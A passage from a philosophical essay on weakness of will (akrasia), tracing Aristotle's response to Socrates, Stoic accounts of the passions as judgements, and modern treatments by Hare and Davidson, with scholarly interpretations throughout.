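Some people had proposed a compromise, on which nothing is stronger than knowledge but akratics have only opinions. Aristotle replies that we would sympathise with someone who gave up a hesitant opinion because of a strong desire, but we blame akratics. He adds in chapter 3 that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know, and gives Heraclitus as an example. So calling the akratic's judgement an opinion doesn't explain why he abandons it.

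Aristotle also distinguishes the akratic from the intemperate person, who chases every pleasure within reach because he thinks he should. Cummings (2022), in *Aristotle's Akratic*, compares four of the characters in Book 7:

| | Knows what is right | Desires what is right | Does what is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-controlled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Akratic | Yes | No | No |
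| Vicious | No | No | No |

Suppose that grapefruit is a better breakfast than cake. The self-controlled person and the akratic (weak-willed) person both know this and both want cake, but only the akratic person eats it. The vicious person eats cake because he thinks it is a good breakfast. If Socrates is right, nobody is akratic, and anyone who seems to be doesn't really know that grapefruit is better.

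Socrates prescribed teaching for wrongdoers, which might work for the intemperate man, since he could be persuaded to change his mind. But the akratic already agrees that he shouldn't do what he is doing, so Aristotle applies a proverb to him: "when water chokes, what can one wash it down with?"

### Having knowledge and using it

Aristotle's own solution, in chapter 3 of Book 7 (1146b31–1147b19), starts from an ambiguity in the word "know". A geometer who is thinking about her lunch knows geometry but isn't using it. Aristotle thinks it would be strange for someone to do wrong while using the knowledge that it is wrong, but not if he has that knowledge without using it.

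Aristotle then points out that acting on a general rule takes two premises, a universal one and a particular one. A man may know that dry food is good for all human beings, that he is a human being, and that food of a certain kind is dry. If he doesn't notice that the food in front of him is of that kind, he can still pass it over and so act against a rule he knows. Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, argues that this man isn't akratic, because he doesn't struggle with temptation and has only failed to notice something.

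Aristotle's next distinction applies directly to the akratic. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense but not in another, because their condition keeps them from using it. Aristotle says that anger and sexual desire also alter the body, and even drive some people mad, so akratics must be in a similar condition. Cummings compares them to someone who knows a tongue-twister but can't say it because a dentist has numbed her lip.

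An akratic, someone who acts against his better judgment, may say "I know I shouldn't be doing this" while he does it. Aristotle thinks saying so doesn't prove that he knows it. Drunk people can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet understand. Knowledge has to become part of a person, which takes time, and Aristotle compares someone who speaks before then to an actor on a stage.

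Aristotle's reply removes the most obvious evidence against Socrates, which is what akratics say about themselves. But if nothing a person says can show that he knows better, the only sign of his ignorance may be that he did the wrong thing, and then the strength premise is true by definition. Aristotle partly avoids this problem by tying the ignorance to a bodily condition, which one could in principle detect without looking at what the person does. He says that the akratic recovers his knowledge as a drunk or a sleeper does, and that we must ask the students of nature how this happens.

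### The sweet food

Aristotle next explains how beliefs lead to action, using what scholars call a practical syllogism. This is reasoning that goes from a universal premise and a particular premise to an action. In the simplest case, someone believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted and that this thing is sweet. He must then taste it at once, provided he can and nothing prevents him.

An akratic has a second universal belief, which forbids tasting. Aristotle doesn't say what this belief is. Adapting one of Moss's suggestions, we can fill it in for a woman who has already eaten two pieces of cake:

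| | Reasoning against eating | Reasoning that serves her appetite |
|---|---|---|
| Universal premise | Avoid eating too many sweet things | Everything sweet is pleasant |
| Particular premise | This third piece is one too many | This piece is sweet |
| Conclusion | Avoid this piece | This piece is pleasant |

Nothing in the right-hand column is false or contradicts the left-hand column. A temperate person would also agree that cake is pleasant. Unlike the drinker in the *Protagoras*, this woman has made no mistake in measurement. Aristotle says that her belief about sweetness opposes right reason only incidentally, but her appetite, which can set her body in motion, truly opposes it. This is also why animals can't be akratic. They have no universal beliefs, only imagination and memories of particular things, so they have no general rule to act against.

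The reasoning in the left-hand column must fail somewhere between the rule and the act. Aristotle says that the "last premise" is a belief about something perceptible and that it determines what we do. While passion lasts, the akratic either doesn't have this premise or has it only in the way that a drunk reciting Empedocles has the verses. Because the last premise isn't universal or systematic knowledge, Aristotle concludes that "the position that Socrates sought to establish actually seems to result", since passion drags about only perceptual knowledge and not knowledge in the strict sense.

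Aristotle therefore ends by largely agreeing with Socrates, whom he began by accusing of denying the facts. But the agreement may help Socrates less than it seems to. The woman's general knowledge that too much cake is bad for her is safe from passion, but Socrates needs her to know which of the acts open to her is best, and that depends on what she knows about eating this piece of cake now. If passion can drag that particular knowledge about, then only the general knowledge is safe, and Socrates needed that less.

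### Losing the particular premise

Most interpreters have taken the "last premise" to be the particular one. On this reading, the woman doesn't register that this piece of cake is one too many, so she never concludes that she should avoid it. David Wiggins and David Bostock defend this view, relying on Aristotle's remark that someone who puts the two premises together must act at once. They take this to mean that the conclusion of a practical syllogism *is* an action, so a woman who doesn't put the cake down hasn't reached the conclusion.

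This account leaves the strength premise intact, since it implies that anyone who grasps what is best in the situation at hand does it. But it makes akrasia look too much like absent-mindedness. Someone who never concludes that she should leave the cake has nothing to set against her appetite. W. D. Ross complained that the account "says nothing of a moral struggle", although Aristotle elsewhere recognises such struggles, and that it doesn't explain how the knowledge came to be missing.

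Erginel (2016), in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, notes that Wiggins and Bostock admit the difficulties but blame Aristotle for them. He thinks they have misread Aristotle's claim that a person acts on his premises if nothing "prevents" him. They take this to mean an outside obstacle, such as being tied to a chair. But in the next sentence Aristotle uses the same verb for a universal belief that stands in the way of tasting, so what prevents someone can be inside him. A woman could then conclude that she should leave the cake, yet her appetite could prevent her from doing so.

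The other word is *protasis*, translated "premise" in "last premise". It can also mean "proposition", and the last proposition in reasoning is its conclusion. David Charles and Paolo Crivelli found a passage in the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle's treatise on the syllogism, where he uses the word for a conclusion. One parallel is weak evidence, because he generally uses the word for premises when discussing syllogisms. But on this reading, the woman can work out that she should leave the cake and struggle with herself before she loses her grip on that thought, which fits much better with what Aristotle says about akrasia elsewhere.

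### Full knowledge and a stronger desire

Other scholars, including Sarah Broadie, think that at least some of Aristotle's akratics see clearly that they are doing wrong and act on their desire anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia* explains how this could fit Aristotle's talk of ignorance. Perhaps nobody counts as having practical knowledge unless they act on it. The akratic's ignorance would then consist in his doing the wrong thing, and would not explain why he does it. On this reading, the strength premise is false as a claim about what moves people and true only as a rule about when to use the word "knowledge".

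Many people would say this reading matches their experience, but it is hard to find in Aristotle's text. According to the Encyclopedia, the main obstacle is his remark that the akratic becomes a knower again when the episode is over. Someone who has eaten a cake can regain her awareness that she shouldn't eat it, but by then it is too late to refrain.

Erginel adds several objections. He counts 23 uses of the word for ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and takes all of them to refer to some failure to grasp a thing. He also notes that Aristotle calls it "strange" to act against knowledge one is using. If using knowledge meant acting on it, acting against it would be impossible rather than strange. Broadie suggests that actors feel their lines, so Aristotle's comparison with actors could fit someone who feels ashamed while giving in. Erginel replies that an actor can say "Plato's theory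 of Forms leads to an infinite regress" passionately without knowing what it means.

Broadie's argument from planning is better. Aristotle says that people sometimes scheme to satisfy an appetite, and Broadie argues that anyone clear-headed enough to scheme should also be able to see that she is doing wrong. Erginel answers that passion may cloud a person's mind about one thing and leave the rest clear. This is possible, but it makes Aristotle's comparison with drunkenness less apt, since a drunk is usually muddled about more than the one fact that would have stopped him.

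### An appearance that nothing contradicts

Moss thinks Aristotle's works on psychology explain how an akratic can struggle and still end up ignorant. In *De Anima*, he says that intellect tells us to hold back because of the future, while appetite urges us on because of what is in front of us. The pleasure at hand appears good without qualification to someone who isn't looking ahead. This appearance comes from *phantasia*, a capacity close to perception that people share with animals. Such an appearance can conflict with what a person believes, just as the sun looks a foot wide to people who believe it is larger than the inhabited earth. So in a loose sense the woman has two opinions of the cake, each with its own desire.

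Moss infers that Aristotle would find it odd for someone to act on an appearance of goodness that they recognise as false, just as it would be odd for someone who knows the sun's size to try to catch it in a net because it looks small. In his essay on dreams, Aristotle describes feverish people to whom lines on a wall look like animals. If the fever is mild, they notice that the appearance is false, but if it is severe, nothing in them contradicts the appearance and they move as if the animals were real. He says that appetites and emotions have similar effects, so that a frightened man takes a stranger for an enemy and a lover takes one for his beloved.

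As Moss reconstructs the case, the woman first judges that she should leave the third piece of cake, and this judgement gives her a desire to leave it. The desire conflicts with her appetite until the appetite grows so strong that she can no longer contradict the false appearance. She then loses her judgement and the desire that depended on it, so nothing is left to oppose her appetite. She still differs from an intemperate person because she eats the cake without ever believing that she should.

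This answers both of Ross's complaints, since the woman struggles and we can see how she came to lose her knowledge. But in the sweet-food example her appetite relies on reasoning, which she presumably couldn't do with her intellect disabled. Moss replies that the appearance can outlast the reasoning that prompted it. A child whose father mentions cake in the cupboard can look for it after the father has fallen asleep. Alternatively, passion may disable only part of the intellect.

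Moss also raises the more serious objection that, unlike lines on a wall, things that appear good attract us. David Hume described a man hanging over a precipice in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows he is safe. If apparent danger can make him tremble despite what he knows, apparent pleasure might make someone eat despite knowing she shouldn't. Moss allows that Aristotle may have overlooked this. If he did, his case that akratics must be ignorant relies on an analogy with ordinary illusions that fails in the respect that matters to his argument.

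Even if the analogy holds, Socrates is only partly vindicated. On Moss's reading, appetite never defeats knowledge that a person is using, but a strong appetite can stop her using it. A man who knows at noon that a second bottle of wine would be bad for him may well drink it at midnight. In the *Protagoras*, the art of measurement was supposed to protect people from false appearances, but if Moss is right, appetite can stop them using it just when they need it.

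### How much the akratic notices

Erginel agrees that, for Aristotle, nobody acts akratically with a clear head, but he denies that akratics must be wholly unaware of what they are doing. Aristotle describes two types of akratic. Impetuous akratics act before they have deliberated, so they never conclude that they shouldn't. Weak akratics deliberate but don't act on their conclusion. Erginel thinks that a weak akratic keeps a dim grasp of the conclusion while he acts, enough to say that he is doing wrong but not enough to stop him. For example, a man on a strict diet may see clearly that he shouldn't eat the chocolate cake and struggle with himself. When he eats it, his mind is clouded and he is no longer in conflict, though the conflict returns when he regrets it afterwards.

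Aristotle's most vivid description of conflict seems to contradict this. He compares the akratic's soul to a body with paralysed limbs, which go left when their owner chooses to move them right. Erginel replies that Aristotle is describing a lasting character, because people remain akratics between lapses, and that Aristotle never says the struggle continues during the lapse. Erginel also cites Aristotle's comparison of akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and of intemperance to a chronic disease.

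Silence about the timing is weak evidence that the struggle stops before the person acts, and the paralysed limbs go wrong while the person is trying to move them. Many people would also say that they have eaten something while wishing they could stop. Erginel mentions in a footnote that the struggle might fade gradually as the person's grasp of the conclusion fades. He doesn't pursue this idea, but it fits such experiences better than a struggle that is over before the first bite. The strength premise would then hold only for clear knowledge, and a person's knowledge of what was best would restrain her less as it became less clear.

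Neither Moss nor Erginel deals fully with people who give in coolly. J. L. Austin remarked that we often succumb to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". Erginel thinks Aristotle can accept this, because the akratic's desires are not irresistible. But Aristotle compares akratics to madmen and drunks, and someone who gives in calmly doesn't much resemble either. Moss more plausibly concedes that Aristotle wasn't trying to explain such cases. Strictly speaking, his akratics give in only to bodily pleasures such as those of food and sex, and he says that people who give in to anger are akratic only in a qualified sense. If cool akrasia exists, it is a counterexample to the strength premise, and Aristotle's explanation doesn't address it.

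Aristotle does think that one kind of understanding, practical wisdom or prudence, is never lost in this way, and that nobody who has it is akratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that prudence requires the virtues of character, and that a person with those virtues has appetites and emotions in full harmony with reason. The akratic loses only an ordinary person's rough grasp of what to do. For prudent people, then, the strength premise holds without exception, but it holds because their appetites do not oppose their judgement, whereas Socrates had claimed that knowledge would prevail even over opposing appetites.

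### The part of the soul that Socrates left out

The *Magna Moralia*, an ethical treatise transmitted among Aristotle's works, states the underlying complaint most bluntly (1182a15–26). It says that Socrates, by making the virtues into sciences, did away with the non-rational part of the soul, and with it passion and character. In *The Peripatetic Interpretation of Plato's Tripartite Psychology*, Vander Waerdt (1985) attributes the treatise to an early member of Aristotle's school, although other scholars have attributed it to Aristotle himself or to a student taking notes. He also shows that its author could misreport earlier philosophers, since the same passage credits Plato with Aristotle's own two-part division of the soul.

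The charge fits the *Protagoras*, where Socrates treats fear as an expectation of evil and giving in to oneself as ignorance. It is less fair to the *Gorgias*, where he warns Callicles about unrestrained appetites. But the *Magna Moralia* is right that if being just is simply knowing something, a person's feelings have no part in making her just.

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the appetites belong to a part of the soul that can't reason for itself but can obey reason, as one obeys a father. He divides the virtues accordingly. Wisdom and prudence are intellectual virtues, whereas generosity and temperance are moral virtues and belong to the part that obeys. A lecture on temperance might therefore give someone a correct opinion without making his appetites any more obedient.

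In Book 6, Aristotle argues that Socrates was right that virtue requires prudence but wrong that it is a form of prudence. Children and wild animals can be brave or self-controlled by nature, but these qualities do harm without understanding, just as a strong man who can't see falls harder. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense only with prudence. Aristotle also agrees with Socrates that the virtues go together. Someone may be brave by nature without being generous, but anyone with prudence has all the virtues.

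Prudence is more than a state of the intellect. Aristotle observes in Book 6 that people can forget what they hold by reason alone, but they can't forget prudence.

### Cleverness

If prudence is so closely tied to virtue, we need another name for the skill of someone like Archelaus, who planned his murders well. In chapter 12 of Book 6, Aristotle calls it cleverness, the ability to do what it takes to hit the target we have set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble and is ruthless if the target is bad. We call both prudent and ruthless people clever because both are good at getting what they aim at. Cleverness, like the skills that Aristotle says can produce opposite results, doesn't determine how its owner will use it.

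Aristotle holds that prudence needs both cleverness and the right target, which virtue supplies. A practical syllogism, or piece of reasoning about what to do, starts from a premise of the form "since what is best is such and such". He says that only a good person can see what belongs there, because wickedness distorts people's view of these starting points. He concludes that no one can be prudent without being good.

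Aristotle keeps much of the Socratic position. He holds that nobody with a full practical understanding of the good lives badly, and that vicious people are mistaken about what is best. But Socrates hoped that understanding would make people good, whereas Aristotle thinks people need to be on the way to being good before they can understand. Archelaus could reason without error and never discover that he should have left the boy alone, because he would always start from the assumption that it is best to be king.

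Aristotle asserts in this chapter that wickedness has this effect, but he doesn't argue for it. One might imagine a villain who sees exactly what a good person sees in an honest life and doesn't want it. Aristotle would presumably say that such a man knows the good only as a drunk knows the verses of Empedocles he recites. That fits someone who repeats moral phrases without understanding them, but it less obviously fits a man who goes on stealing even though he can explain in detail why an honest life is better and advise his friends well about how to live one.

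## The Stoic version, in which passions are false judgements

Aristotle thought that teaching alone can't make people temperate, because their appetites belong to a part of the soul that doesn't reason. The Stoics denied that adults have any such part. Zeno of Citium, a keen reader of dialogues about Socrates, founded their school in Athens around 300 BCE. Chrysippus, its greatest theorist, led it from about 230 to 206 BCE. Only fragments of his many books survive, and much of what we know about his view of the passions comes from Galen, a physician of the second century CE who quoted him to refute him.

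### How an adult comes to act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* describes the steps that the Stoics thought lead to action. Suppose the woman who has already eaten two pieces of cake sees a third. She can't help having the impression that it would be appropriate to eat it, but she can assent to that impression or withhold her assent. If she assents, this produces an impulse, and she eats.

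Chrysippus compared people to a cylinder and a cone at the top of a slope. The same push starts both moving, but the cylinder rolls straight down and the cone veers off because of their shapes. Similarly, the same cake gives two people the same impression, and whether each assents depends on what their mind is like. He concluded that people are responsible for their assents, even though fate determines everything.

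According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, the Stoics pictured the soul as an octopus. Its arms are the five senses, speech and reproduction, and they grow from a commanding faculty in the heart. Impression, assent, impulse and reason are powers of this one faculty. Chrysippus described impulse as reason ordering a person to act. The woman therefore has no appetite that could push her towards the cake against her reason. Animals and young children have no reason, so they act on their impressions without assenting to them.

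In *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*, Richard Sorabji (2000) finds it hard to believe that an impulse is just a judgement. He points out that someone can judge that a punishment would serve a man right without wanting to punish him. Someone can also want to do a forbidden thing because it would be exciting, without thinking it appropriate in any way.

### The soldier who fears death

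For Chrysippus, a passion consists of two judgements. One is that something good or bad is at hand, and the other is that it is appropriate to react in a certain way. The Stoics recognised four basic passions:

| | Something good | Something bad |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Pleasure: it is right to feel uplifted | Distress: it is right to feel a sinking |
| Future | Appetite: it is right to reach for it | Fear: it is right to avoid it |

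Other passions are varieties of these. Anger, for example, is an appetite for revenge, and pity is distress at someone else's misfortune.

*Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered* (Shogry 2026) gives the example of a soldier who fears dying in battle. He judges that death is bad and is coming, and that it is appropriate to weep, cower and hide. The Stoics think both judgements are false.

The Stoics hold that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Whatever is good must always benefit people, just as whatever is hot always heats, and they deny that life, health or wealth ever makes a person happier. They call these things "preferred indifferents": indifferent because they are neither good nor bad, and preferred because it is normally right to choose them over death, disease and poverty. On this view, a soldier who cowers from death is wrong to think it bad and also wrong to respond by cowering. He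 may reasonably prefer to survive, but the Stoics think it is sometimes appropriate to give up his life to save others who are fleeing the battlefield.

This theory of value supports the strongest form of the benefit premise. If virtue is the whole of happiness, then Archelaus gained nothing from the murders that made him king. Vlastos doubted that Socrates held such a view, because it seemed to leave a traveller no reason to prefer a clean bed to a filthy one. The Stoics could tell the traveller to take the clean bed, as a preferred indifferent, without expecting it to make him happier.

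Ancient critics thought this was incoherent. If health makes no difference to happiness, and happiness is the goal of everything we do, it is hard to see why anyone should pursue health. The Encyclopedia favours Jacob Klein's answer. When we choose health, we are usually acting on our best guess about what Zeus, the rational mind that governs the universe, has planned for us. A person lives well by choosing in this way, whether or not she gets what she chooses, much as a dancer can dance well without obtaining anything. This answer makes the theory consistent, but it depends on there being a providential plan.

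### Nothing left to overpower knowledge

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates treated fear as the expectation of evil but didn't explain how hunger or anger could be beliefs. The Stoics extended his treatment of fear to all the passions. A dry throat is a sensation and requires no assent, but craving a drink involves judging that the drink is good and that one should reach for it.

This repairs the Socratic argument at its weakest point. Most people say that pleasure overcomes a drinker's knowledge, and Plato's divided soul included a part that could overcome it. If the Stoics are right, the drinker has only his judgements, so only another judgement could overcome his knowledge. But the Stoics call a belief knowledge only if it is "secure and unchangeable by reason". So someone who knows that he shouldn't drink won't let any argument or tempting impression persuade him otherwise.

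Part of this is again true by definition. But the claim that adults are motivated only by their judgements is about how minds work, and it could be false.

The Stoics may also not need the full desire premise. In *Stoic Psychopathology*, Eric Brown (2006) denies that they thought people always act for the sake of what seems good to them. Someone who picks up a cloak on a cold day may judge only that it is appropriate to take it, not that it will make her life go well. On his reading, happiness is still people's final goal, but not every impulse has to be a desire for happiness.

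### Why the sage can't go wrong

The Stoics called a person with complete virtue a sage. A sage assents only to "cognitive" impressions, which represent a fact so clearly and accurately that they could not be false. An ordinary person has one when she stands in a sunny field at noon and it appears to her that it is day. When matters are less clear, she may assent anyway, whereas a sage withholds assent. The argument that sages always act rightly is then short:

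1. Adults act only when they assent to the impression that an act is appropriate.
2. A sage assents only to impressions that can't be false.
3. Therefore whatever a sage does is appropriate.

A sage doesn't need to know everything. She can't foresee every storm, so she wants to reach harbour only on condition that nothing prevents it, and she hasn't made a mistake if her ship sinks.

A virtuous person also cannot misuse her virtue the way a doctor can misuse medical skill. Her knowledge covers what she should do, and she has no separate desire that could lead her to use it for another purpose. To act unjustly, she would have to judge, falsely, that an unjust act was appropriate.

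The *Hippias Minor* raised a problem for Socrates by asking who was best at saying false things on purpose. The Stoics accepted that a sage will sometimes do this, for example to calm a sick child or mislead an enemy, but they denied that it makes her a liar, because they thought a lie comes from a vicious character. Chrysippus added that she doesn't harm the people she misleads, because she gives them only a false impression, and assenting to it is their own doing. Chrysippus's argument sounds like an excuse. The distinction between lying and saying something false is more useful, because it locates the wrong in the speaker's judgement rather than in her skill with words.

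The sage still has feelings, with joy in place of pleasure, wishing in place of appetite, and caution in place of fear. Joy, for example, is her response to virtuous actions, which really are good. The Stoics gave her no counterpart to distress, since nothing bad is present in her own life.

Brown explains that the Stoic sage must never misjudge a sense impression, must be a master of argument, and must have no false beliefs, because an opponent could use a single one to argue her out of a true one. Each of her beliefs must also have support from her other beliefs. To be brave, she has to understand logic and physics as well as ethics. Everyone else lacks virtue completely, however much progress they have made, just as people drown whether they are near the surface or far below it.

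The Stoics said that the sage was "rarer than the Phoenix", and Chrysippus did not claim to be one. They accepted that someone might become a sage without noticing, since it is hard to tell when one has given up one's last false belief. Even if no passion can overpower a sage's knowledge, Chrysippus seems to have thought that drunkenness or illness could destroy it, although his predecessor Cleanthes disagreed.

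Stoic theory therefore guarantees good conduct only for sages, who may never have existed. It doesn't imply that someone who knows a great deal, but less than a sage, will act better than other people.

### The runner and Medea

Plato divided the soul because a thirsty man can want a drink and refuse it at the same time. In *Emotional Conflict and the Divided Self*, Sorabji quotes Plutarch's report of the Stoic answer, which is that a single mind turns first one way and then the other, too quickly for us to notice the change. On this view, the thirsty man judges that he should drink, then that he shouldn't, then that he should, and mistakes this for a struggle between two parts of himself.

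If the change of judgement is too fast to notice, introspection can neither confirm nor refute it. Leontius is an awkward case for the Stoics because he curses his eyes while looking at the corpses. They would have to say that he alternates between wanting to look and cursing himself for it.

Sorabji thinks the Stoics didn't need the theory. Plato compared wanting and refusing to pulling and pushing, but an arm can be *ready* to do both at once, and perhaps one mind can similarly entertain two opposed judgements. This would keep the mind undivided but somewhat weaken the strength premise. An ordinary person could judge correctly that she should stop drinking while also judging that she should go on, and we would need to explain why one judgement moved her rather than the other. The sage would not face this conflict, because she has no false judgement to oppose the true one.

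Chrysippus also distinguished passion from a simple mistake. He said that a person walking can stop when she chooses, but a runner's legs carry her further than she wants to go. Passions are "excessive" impulses in the same way. He observed that lovers and angry people want to have their way whether or not it is better, even if it will harm them.

Galen contrasts two parents from Greek legend, probably following Chrysippus. Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. He misjudged what mattered, but as Galen presents him, he didn't act against his own better judgement. Medea killed her children to take revenge on her husband, Jason, although she knew better. Sorabji thinks she lacked the ability to stick to a true judgement. He also thinks rapid oscillation between judgements describes her well, because she alternates between speaking of revenge and of the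 evil she is about to do.

The Stoics can answer the apparent counterexample of Medea by saying that her judgement, though true, was too weak to count as knowledge. Everyone except the sage has unstable judgements, but Brown explains that passions in particular get out of control because judgements about what will make us happy or wretched move us most strongly. On this account, Medea's own judgement carries her away, not a force outside her reason. Still, the comparison with a runner implies that reason can't always stop what it has started.

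Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century CE, described how this happens in anger. A man judges that it is right to take revenge because someone has wronged him. His anger then grows until he wants revenge whatever happens and no longer cares whether it is right. Sorabji reads this as an attempt to reconcile two Stoic accounts of passion, one in which it is a mistake and another in which it is disobedience to one's own reason. The man first makes a mistake, then disobeys even his own mistaken reasoning.

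### Grief that fades and animals that rage

Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BCE, thought Plato was right to recognise irrational powers in the soul. Galen approvingly reports Posidonius's objections to Chrysippus.

One objection is that a widow may grieve less after a year, although she still believes that her husband's death is bad. If her grief were simply that judgement, it should have lasted as long as the judgement did. Chrysippus noticed this problem and suggested that people go on believing that their situation is bad, but that as the belief ages, the inner sinking lessens, and so does the impulse towards it. So the widow judges it less appropriate to grieve. Other Stoic definitions require the belief to be "fresh". A fresh belief need not be recent, since Artemisia kept hers fresh by building the Mausoleum in memory of her husband.

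Posidonius complained that the word "fresh" explains nothing. He compared the emotional side of the soul to a runaway horse, which the rider can control again only once it has tired itself out. He also observed that people may accept that an evil is coming yet feel no fear until they picture it. Sorabji agrees that judgement is often not enough to produce emotion, and mentions Britons in the 1930s who accepted that Hitler's invasion of Czechoslovakia was bad and warranted a response, but couldn't imagine it vividly enough to feel anything.

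Brown defends Chrysippus by pointing out that he explains only how distress lessens, not how it vanishes while the judgement of badness remains. For Brown, a fresh belief is one that includes a judgement that some reaction is appropriate. This makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't answer Posidonius' question of why the same belief includes this judgement at first and not months later. The answer matters for Socrates because, if tiredness or a vivid picture can change how strongly a belief moves someone, what people do may depend on more than what they believe.

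Posidonius also appealed to animals and children. Cocks and quails fight when there is nothing to gain but victory, and children kick and bite to win. If passions require assent, and assent requires reason, neither animals nor children can be angry, and Posidonius was ashamed to agree with his fellow Stoics that they cannot. Galen adds a story about the musician Damon, who came upon drunken young men behaving wildly to a piper's tune in the Phrygian mode. He told the piper to change to the Dorian mode, and they calmed down at once, surely without having learned from the new tune that their earlier beliefs were false.

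The Stoic reply relies on what Seneca called first movements, which are involuntary reactions such as a jolt of alarm. They happen before a person assents to anything, so they are not yet passions. Even a sage can have them. Sorabji thinks Seneca would treat the effect of music as a first movement, and that the same idea could explain why animals seem to have emotions. Seneca noted that an animal's frenzied bellowing can suddenly give way to quiet grazing.

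The idea of first movements works well for people who cry at a play, but Sorabji doubts that it covers every case. Many people are afraid of flying although they judge that it is safe and that they shouldn't avoid it. Their fear can last a whole flight, and calling it a first movement seems to be a way to save the theory. Sorabji concludes that an appearance of danger can take the place of a judgement.

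The Stoics could give up the word "fear" here and still keep what they need for the strength premise, because a nervous passenger who boards the plane does what she judges best even if her hands shake. A passenger who cancels her ticket while insisting that flying is perfectly safe is a harder case. A Stoic has to say that she judged, at least for a moment, that she should stay at home when she cancelled.

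### Whether every passion must be false

On the usual reading, the Stoics argued that sages have no passions because all passions are false beliefs and sages have no false beliefs. Shogry notes that no surviving text directly states that all passions are false, and Cicero describes one that seems to be a true belief. Socrates persuaded the young aristocrat Alcibiades that he was no better than a labourer, and Alcibiades wept and begged Socrates to take away his disgraceful character and make him virtuous. By Stoic standards, Alcibiades was right that something bad was present, since his character was vicious and vice really is bad.

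Brown infers that the defect common to all passions is weakness, not falsehood. On this reading, Alcibiades' distress rests on a true belief that he holds insecurely. Other scholars reply that Alcibiades was right about his vice but wrong to judge that weeping and despair were appropriate. Sorabji suggests that he should have resolved to improve instead.

Shogry accepts, for the sake of argument, that Alcibiades made this second mistake, and asks whether it set him back. Plutarch reports that Chrysippus recognised some fears, griefs and deceptions that "harm us but do not make us worse". To explain how a false belief could do this, Shogry imagines a patient, Billy, who will take the medicine he needs only if he has a useless serum first. A wise doctor gives him a placebo and tells him it is the serum, and this false belief leads Billy to take his medicine, as he should. Likewise, Alcibiades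 may not yet be able to see how bad his vice is without breaking down. It is better for him to see it and weep than to weep over lost money, as he might otherwise have done.

Shogry admits that some of this is speculation, and it relies heavily on one sentence in a hostile source. But it gives a believable picture of how people learn. Alcibiades learned something true about himself from Socrates, but in learning it he made a mistake that only further progress could remove.

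Posidonius noticed that most students of Stoicism don't react like Alcibiades. They accept that they are vicious and that vice is the greatest of evils, yet usually feel no distress. He thought they were unmoved because they had reached the conclusion by reasoning and had never pictured it. Chrysippus could answer that they don't judge distress appropriate. But if Posidonius was right, people can sincerely accept the most important truth about their own lives without being moved by it.

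## Modern versions of the claim and studies that test it

R. M. Hare, an English philosopher who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it whenever she can. Posidonius, by contrast, thought that a sincere value judgement can leave a person unmoved. Hare's claim closely resembles the strength premise, but it concerns what people think they ought to do, not what they know to be best for themselves.

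### Hare on saying "I ought"

Hare's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out, starts from the idea that the function of value judgements is to guide conduct:

1. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
2. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me do this."
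3. So "I ought to do this" entails "Let me do this", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement must accept the command.
4. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is able to.
5. Therefore anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something now does it, if she can.

Hare had two explanations for people who seem to act against their own judgement. He thought that some, such as Medea, can't help themselves. Others say they "ought" to do something in what he called an "inverted commas" sense, meaning only that most people would say they ought to. On the second explanation, when the brother who cheats over an inheritance admits he is doing wrong, he is only reporting what his neighbours think.

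People who act against what they say is right are sometimes powerless to do otherwise and sometimes insincere, but these explanations don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream pudding that a college kitchen had cut into one portion per diner. He didn't snatch or gobble, so he wasn't powerless, and he may well have sincerely believed he shouldn't take the second.

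Hare thought that if the judgement "this is the best thing to do" did not guarantee action, it would be like "this is the roundest stone here", and there is nothing odd about judging one stone the roundest and picking up another. But a judgement could also guide conduct by normally giving people a motive, even if they don't always act on it.

Hare's view also gives knowledge no special role, because on that view a man who sincerely thinks he ought to persecute his neighbours will do so as reliably as a just man will refrain. Even if people never act against their principles, their principles could all be bad.

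### Davidson and the undecided detective

The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to keep a close link between judgement and action, but he was "absolutely certain" that people sometimes act against their better judgement. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) he states two principles. If someone judges one act better than another, she wants to do it more. If she wants to do one act more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do the first if she does either intentionally. These are nearly the same principles that Vlastos supplied for the *Protagoras*, and together they seem to rule out weakness of will.

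Davidson's way out depends on a distinction between judgements. A drinker might reach four in turn:

- In light of tomorrow's hangover, stopping is better.
- In light of the taste, another glass is better.
- In light of everything I have considered, stopping is better.
- Stopping is better.

Davidson's weak-willed drinker judges that, given all the available reasons, it would be better not to have another glass, and then has one. He hasn't contradicted himself, because that judgement is conditional on those reasons, and the unconditional judgement that not drinking is better doesn't follow logically from it. The Encyclopedia compares him to Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. But the drinker has broken a rule of rationality, which is to do what one judges best on all the available reasons. The taste gave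 him a reason to drink, but not one he thinks good enough.

Michael Bratman objected to Davidson's account with the example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence before deciding what is best. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is best, much as Hare would say that Sam doesn't really think he ought to stop.

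According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Davidson's unconditional judgements are equivalent to intentions. If so, the claim that nobody acts against them is believable but not very Socratic. It means roughly that people don't intentionally do one thing while intending to do another instead. Socrates needed a person's considered view of what is best to determine her intention, but Davidson allows her to intend something that conflicts with that view.

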